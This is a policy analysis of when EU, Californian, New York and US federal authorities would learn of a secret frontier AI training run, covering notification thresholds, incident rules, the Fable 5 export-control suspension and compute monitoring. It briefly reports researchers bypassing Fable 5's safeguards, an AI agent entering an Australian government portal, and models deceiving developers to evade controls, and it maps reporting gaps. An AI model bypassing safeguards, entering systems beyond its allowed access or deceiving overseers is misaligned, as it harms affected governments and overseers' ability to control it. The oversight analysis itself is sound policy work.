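Suppose a Californian lab with several billion dollars of revenue has finished its trials and starts its final run on 1 December 2026. It trains on 320,000 H100s until 1 March 2027 and performs 10²⁷ FLOP. The run passes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP within a day, and the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in California and New York after nine days.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. A lab that has set aside 320,000 chips for 90 days knows by the first day that it will cross the threshold, so its notice is due by 15 December.

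The notice has to show that the model meets the condition, and an estimate of the compute is enough. To learn about the method, the Commission would have to ask for the technical documentation. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can't stop a training run in California, but it can tell a provider to restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it.

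The lab might not have to notify anyone, because the Act doesn't cover research and development before a model goes on the market. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, providers should estimate their compute before a large pretraining run begins, so a lab that planned to sell the model in Europe would probably notify early, but one that meant to keep the model for its own research could argue that it had nothing to report. The guidelines also treat later training by the same provider as part of the original model's life cycle. If the new method were a kind of reinforcement learning, the lab could apply it to a model it had already reported, and the Commission would get no second notice.

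California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a report on each new model when they release it. Those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summary is due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

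Of these duties, only the quarterly summary could reveal an unreleased model, but it covers models in use. If our lab files at the end of each calendar quarter, its December summary needn't include a model that is one month into training. The March summary would come 30 days after the run finished.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a month into the run. It has the same compute and revenue thresholds and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, but only from 2028, long after this run would have ended.

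The last two dates in the table assume that the lab releases its model 218 days after training ends, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

| Date | Event | Who would learn of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | The run starts | No authority, unless the lab volunteers |
| 15 December | EU notification deadline | The European Commission, if the lab plans to sell the model in Europe |
| 31 December | Quarterly summary to California | Probably nobody, because the model isn't in use |
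| 1 January 2027 | RAISE Act takes effect | New York, if there is an incident |
| 1 March | The run ends | Nobody new |
| 31 March | Next quarterly summary | California, if the lab has begun to use the model and has assessed the risks |
| Early September | 30 days before release | The US government, if the lab volunteers |
| Early October | Release | Everyone |

The Commission could therefore know two weeks into the run, and the US government might not know until six months after it.

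### When something goes wrong during the run

The authorities could learn sooner if there were an incident. California gives labs 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will give them 72 hours. If the lab discovered a serious incident on 10 January, it should report it to New York by 13 January and to California by 25 January.

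California defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over the model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. If a rival stole the weights halfway through the run and nobody was hurt, the lab wouldn't have to report the theft under this law.

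Reports to American states may also do little to help other countries. In 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal, and Australia learned of it only after a delay. Under the two state laws, developers report incidents to offices in California and New York, but neither law requires them to warn the government whose system their agent has entered.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the largest fine is less than 1 per cent of the estimated cost of training GPT-6 Astra. A company that cared about its reputation would probably still comply, but the fine alone wouldn't deter one that thought it was about to beat its rivals.

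### What Washington has asked for

The main federal instrument is an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model", and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

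The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of how well they perform in cyber operations. A model that was exceptionally good at AI research but unremarkable at hacking might not be covered, even though it could matter more in a race.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does much of the US government's testing, and Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work. Neither can legally demand access to a model, but both see important ones before the public does. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company worked with the US government and the British institute to test Claude Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, by which time training was over.

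CAISI may not publish what it learns. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models days after the June order. Without those evaluations, other governments and the public would have to rely on what the developer chose to disclose.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, comes closer to covering a training run in progress. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment both during training and after release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. An internal team and an outside auditor are to check the controls and report to an independent committee of the board.

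An auditor might therefore learn of a sprint while it was under way. But the accord is voluntary, and its reports go to the company's own board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing. Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and the neoclouds haven't signed it, so it doesn't cover most of the cloud providers that would see a customer reallocating its chips.

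Congress may add a binding duty. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, has been rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. That could cover internal work that the present rules miss. But the full text wasn't public at the end of November, and her Republican co-sponsor hadn't agreed to the changes.

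Democrats will control both houses from January, but Trump can veto their bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for frontier-safety rules but describes their scope and timing as uncertain. The administration has been trying to weaken the state laws. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these attempts was a statute, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act still stood. On 2 December, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

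### The 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5

The federal government can act very quickly once it knows about a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with strong safeguards against use in hacking. It gave a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to a small group of trusted partners. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify some software vulnerabilities, and the government learned of their report.

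At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including the company's own employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer worldwide. Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable 5 a short prompt about once a minute, and it stopped working at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

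The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and access returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic has an interest in this account, but if it is right, the government withdrew a product over an ability that was already widely available.

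The letter was of the "is-informed" type, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell one company privately that it now needs an export licence. The bureau has often used such letters for chip equipment going to China. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress in July that no interagency review had been necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). That is one reason the government could move so fast, since an ordinary licence application would have involved the State, Defense and Energy departments.

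Lawyers disagree about whether the letter was lawful. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal authority plausible, while *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, is more doubtful. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by particular countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

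The main dispute is over what counts as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, but only if doing so "releases" the technology. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer without ever seeing the model's weights or code, and the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release. The government could reply that a foreign developer might distill the model from its answers. But the same regulations don't treat a compiled program as a release of its source code, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the program. A plaintiff had challenged the order in court by 23 June.

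The government's case is much stronger for an employee who works directly with the weights, because the weights probably are the technology. A letter of this kind could therefore apply to an internal run and force a lab to take its foreign researchers off the project overnight, although citizens and permanent residents could continue. Losing a large part of the team might delay a sprint by weeks, but the lab would still have its chips.

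The government can send such a letter only if it knows there is something to control. In June it knew because Anthropic had released the model and Amazon's researchers had tested it. Nobody outside the lab would have tested a model still in training. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they avoid the voluntary route. That threat may persuade a lab to come forward before a release, but a lab that planned no release would have less to fear from it.

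### Small runs, internal models and state projects

A better method could make the compute thresholds obsolete before legislators had heard of it. A 90-day run on 30,000 rented H200s would stay just under the threshold used by California and New York, but with a method ten times as efficient, it could approach the old frontier. The run would still exceed the EU's lower threshold, which would apply if the developer wanted to sell the model in Europe. With a method a hundred times as efficient, a run on 3,000 H100s could approach the old frontier and stay under the EU's threshold too.

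The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, and it can also change the threshold. California's Department of Technology is due to recommend updates to that state's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to pass them. The Commission would need to know about a model to designate it, and would need to know how much more efficient the new method was to lower the threshold accordingly. The discoverer would have strong reasons to hide that efficiency gain.

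Revenue rules leave another gap. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no sales isn't a large developer under SB 53. If its training run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, it would have to report critical incidents and publish a report at release, but it wouldn't have to give the state a safety framework or the quarterly summaries. Ilya Sutskever founded such a company, Safe Superintelligence, in 2024 and said its first product would be a safe superintelligence. A company that kept to that plan would have no revenue or releases to trigger the rules until it had built the superintelligence.

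Government projects have the widest exemptions. The EU AI Act excludes models used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A US national laboratory has no revenue as US state laws define it, and a state would struggle to enforce those laws against the federal government anyway. An Emirati ministry or a Chinese government institute is outside a US state's law unless it does business in that state. Each government would know about its own projects, but it would be in charge of overseeing the same work it was trying to scale quickly.

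### Why chips are easier to watch than methods

A new method can be shared in a file, a notebook or a conversation, but the chips that run it fill buildings, and 320,000 H100s with their cooling draw about 450 megawatts. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies four properties that make compute easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large clusters are detectable. Owners can exclude people from using chips, which is much harder to do with an idea. Chips can be counted and their speed measured. Only a few companies make the chips and the machines that produce them.

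These properties help less in a sprint, because the chips are already installed. Satellite photos would show the same building before and after the lab switched methods. The electricity bill might hardly change, since the chips were already busy. The power draw of thousands of chips rises and falls together during a training job, so a site operator or power company might notice a new pattern, but it wouldn't show which model was being trained. To detect a sprint, an authority would need information about how the chips were being used.

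Sastry and colleagues discuss several ways to give oversight bodies visibility into AI compute. Cloud providers and developers could report large amounts of training compute. Governments could keep an international register of AI chips. Providers could also monitor workloads to confirm a few facts about a job without exposing its code or data. A register would show who could scale a new method quickly, but not whether anyone had started, so the reports and monitoring matter more here.

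Cloud companies already keep most of the necessary records because they bill by the chip-hour. At the rate used in earlier sections, one H100 performs about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so

$$\frac{10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}}{1.44 \times 10^{18}\ \text{FLOP per chip-hour}} \approx 69\ \text{million chip-hours}$$

Our lab, with 320,000 H100s, would use that much in nine days. If its provider had another 15 days to report, the authority would know by Christmas Day, more than two months before the run ended.

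If a customer split a 10²⁶ FLOP run equally among three cloud providers, each would see only 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and none would have to report it. To detect the full run, the authority would need a lower threshold and a way to add up one customer's use across all its suppliers, including use through subsidiaries and resellers. That is why proposals of this kind usually include a know-your-customer rule, similar to banks' identity checks.

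Even then, chip-hours would be much more useful for detecting newcomers than for monitoring leading labs. OpenAI uses more than 69 million chip-hours every two days for research and its customers, so the authority would learn nothing new from a report that it had passed the threshold. The provider might be able to tell training from inference by the traffic between chips, but OpenAI is always training something. To detect a rapid scale-up of a new method, the authority would need to know what the lab planned to run.

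Sastry and colleagues also warn that reports could leak trade secrets or private information, and that control over compute could concentrate power in whoever collects the reports. They recommend exempting small users. They acknowledge that better algorithms will weaken any rule based on compute, and that some narrow models may be dangerous even if they use little of it.

### The American reporting rules that lapsed

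The United States briefly had part of such a system. President Biden's order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), required the Commerce Department to collect three kinds of reports. Developers had to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including planned runs, and their safety-test results. Anyone with a very large cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Cloud companies were to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

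The order counted a cluster as very large if its chips were in one data centre, were linked by a fast network and could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speed, or half as many at 8-bit speed. Very few clusters would have qualified at first, but by 2026 the rule would have covered many of the sites that matter for a sprint.

In September 2024 the department proposed to make the reports quarterly and to have them cover activities planned for the next six months. Under that rule, our lab's run would have appeared in a report before it started if the lab had already planned it when it filed. A lab that discovered its method in October and started training in December might not have reported the run until the new year. In January 2024 the department had also proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have given cloud providers 15 days to report a foreign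 customer's large training run.

It had not finished either rule when Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026). The closest replacement is the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad to Chinese companies. It gives overseas data centres a strong reason to identify their customers, but an American start-up could rent the same cluster without anyone telling the US government.

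### Checking where chips are

Congress has concentrated on where chips go. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have location verification, and sellers to report any chips that ended up in the wrong place. In November 2026, members of both parties were trying to add language from it and several related bills to the annual defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. The Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader supported adding chip restrictions. At the start of December the measure was still a proposal. Nvidia, under pressure over its sales to China, had announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

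A simple form of location check measures delay. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of $t$ milliseconds means that the chip is at most

$$d = \frac{t}{2} \times 200\ \text{km}$$

away. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow reply proves little, because congestion can also cause delay, but a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia can't answer a server in Kuala Lumpur in 10 milliseconds from Beijing.

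Such checks would help with smuggled chips, whose number in China is uncertain by a factor of more than five. They would also give governments a better estimate of who could sprint. But most of the chips capable of a sprint are where they should be, and the checks wouldn't detect a sprint on those chips.

### Which holders are easiest to see

Who else is involved in running the chips makes a large difference to how soon an authority could find out.

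| Holder | Outsiders who might notice the run | Duty to tell an authority | Likely first official notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, on its own chips | Almost none | EU notice, if it plans to sell the model there | Two weeks, or after training |
| A lab renting from three clouds | Each cloud company, in part | The lab's duties only | Two weeks, or whenever a landlord speaks up |
| A start-up renting 30,000 H200s | One landlord, and perhaps its lenders | EU notice, if it plans to sell the model there | Possibly at release |
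| An Emirati project in Abu Dhabi | OpenAI and Oracle, as operators | Conditions of American export approvals | Days, if it displaces the operators |
| A company in China | Chinese authorities and suppliers | None to Western bodies | Release or intelligence |

Google would be the hardest of the American holders to observe from outside, because it owns its chips and doesn't need to rent from another company. An authority might learn more from Google's staff. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety. An engineer could make such a report on the second day of a run, long before any deadline, but would first have to believe that the run was dangerous.

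The companies that rent chips to a lab can see how heavily it uses them, and some of these companies also compete with it. The Fable 5 case suggests that such companies talk to the government. Amazon is Anthropic's main supplier and also employs the researchers who found the weakness. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, and told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

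The company renting compute to the start-up would see the whole cluster and could easily recognise a long training job. It would have little reason to report a customer who paid on time, and no American rule would require it to.

In Abu Dhabi, how soon oversight bodies would see a run depends mostly on who is using the chips. If OpenAI ran the job, it would be as visible as any other OpenAI run. If the UAE took over the chips for its own project, the American operators would notice at once and could tell Washington the same day. The UAE could avoid that only by using chips that Emirati staff already operated, and it has far fewer of those.

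China requires companies to register generative AI services before offering them to the public, but the rule exempts internal research. The Chinese government would probably know if one of the country's largest companies were scaling up a new method quickly, especially if the government had supplied the chips. Western governments would have to rely on intelligence, leaks from staff or changes in how much compute the company rented abroad. None of these would provide information by a set date, and if they all failed, Western governments would first learn of the effort from the finished model.
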